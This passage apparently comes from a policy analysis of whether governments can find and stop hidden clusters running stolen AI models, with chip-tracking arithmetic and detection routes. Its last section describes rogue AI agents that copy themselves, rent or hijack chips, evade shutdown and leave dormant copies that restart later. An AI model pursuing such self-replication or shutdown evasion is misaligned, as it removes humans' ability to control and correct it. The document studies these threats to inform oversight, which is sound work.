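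### Could anyone find a hidden cluster?

Barnett is pessimistic about stopping a model once its weights have spread. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which governments could plausibly find and monitor. But the finished model runs on a few chips, and its weights are easy to copy. To stop people from running it, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, including those in states that refuse to take part. Barnett concludes that prevention could become effectively impossible. The paper is about models dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, but the reasoning would apply to any model of similar size.

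Governments could keep any service from becoming as large as the leading commercial ones even if their tracking of chips were far from perfect, but tracking would have to be almost perfect to rule out a service with one server. Suppose the world has ten million suitable chips and governments keep track of 99% of them. The other 100,000 could fill 12,500 servers and serve about 44 million casual customers. If governments tracked 99.99%, the remaining 1,000 chips would still fill 125 servers, enough for more than 400,000 customers.

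A service drawing 20 kW would be hard to find by its power use, because a great many bakeries, workshops and small server rooms draw as much. Barnett suggests that hidden facilities could be found through satellite images, the electricity grid and suppliers' paperwork, which seems realistic for a site drawing 20,000 kW but not for a single server.

A rogue model service that is open to the public has to let customers find it. It needs adverts, a website and subscribers, and it usually takes payments, so investigators can learn that it exists and start on its domain name, internet connection and income without knowing where its chips are. Someone who runs a stolen model for private use needs none of these and might stay hidden indefinitely. The argument that clusters can be hidden is therefore strongest for private use, and is a fairly weak reason to think a public service would escape notice.

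In an uncooperative jurisdiction, foreign police might know exactly which building houses the cluster and still have no way to enter it. If the government there runs or protects the service, monitoring the chips wouldn't help either. None of the 20 mechanisms that Ansari assessed is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### If the operator is an AI system

So far the operators have been people, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "rogue replication", in which AI agents become able to copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown, and then keep running without authorisation. Barnett, citing a 2024 analysis by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, raises a similar possibility in which the system also adapts to attempts to shut it down.

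Such a system would have the same physical needs. If it were the size of K3, it would need eight B300s or their equivalent for each working copy, and it would have to rent, steal or hijack them. Renting would cost at least $13,000 a month per copy, so the system would need an income or somebody else's account. Identity checks at cloud companies therefore matter more against such a system than against human operators, who can also buy a server and keep it in a back room.

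Police would have nobody to arrest. If the system didn't sell anything, they would also have no customers to warn and no website to seize. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that no single authority could order a shutdown everywhere the copies were running.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) focuses on cutting off what copies of a rogue AI system depend on, such as data centres, networks and electricity. In the most severe cases, this would mean shutting down infrastructure that people also need. Even a shutdown might not be enough, because the system could leave dormant copies that restart when the emergency measures end. A dormant copy of a model like K3 would need a two-terabyte disk but no AI chips.
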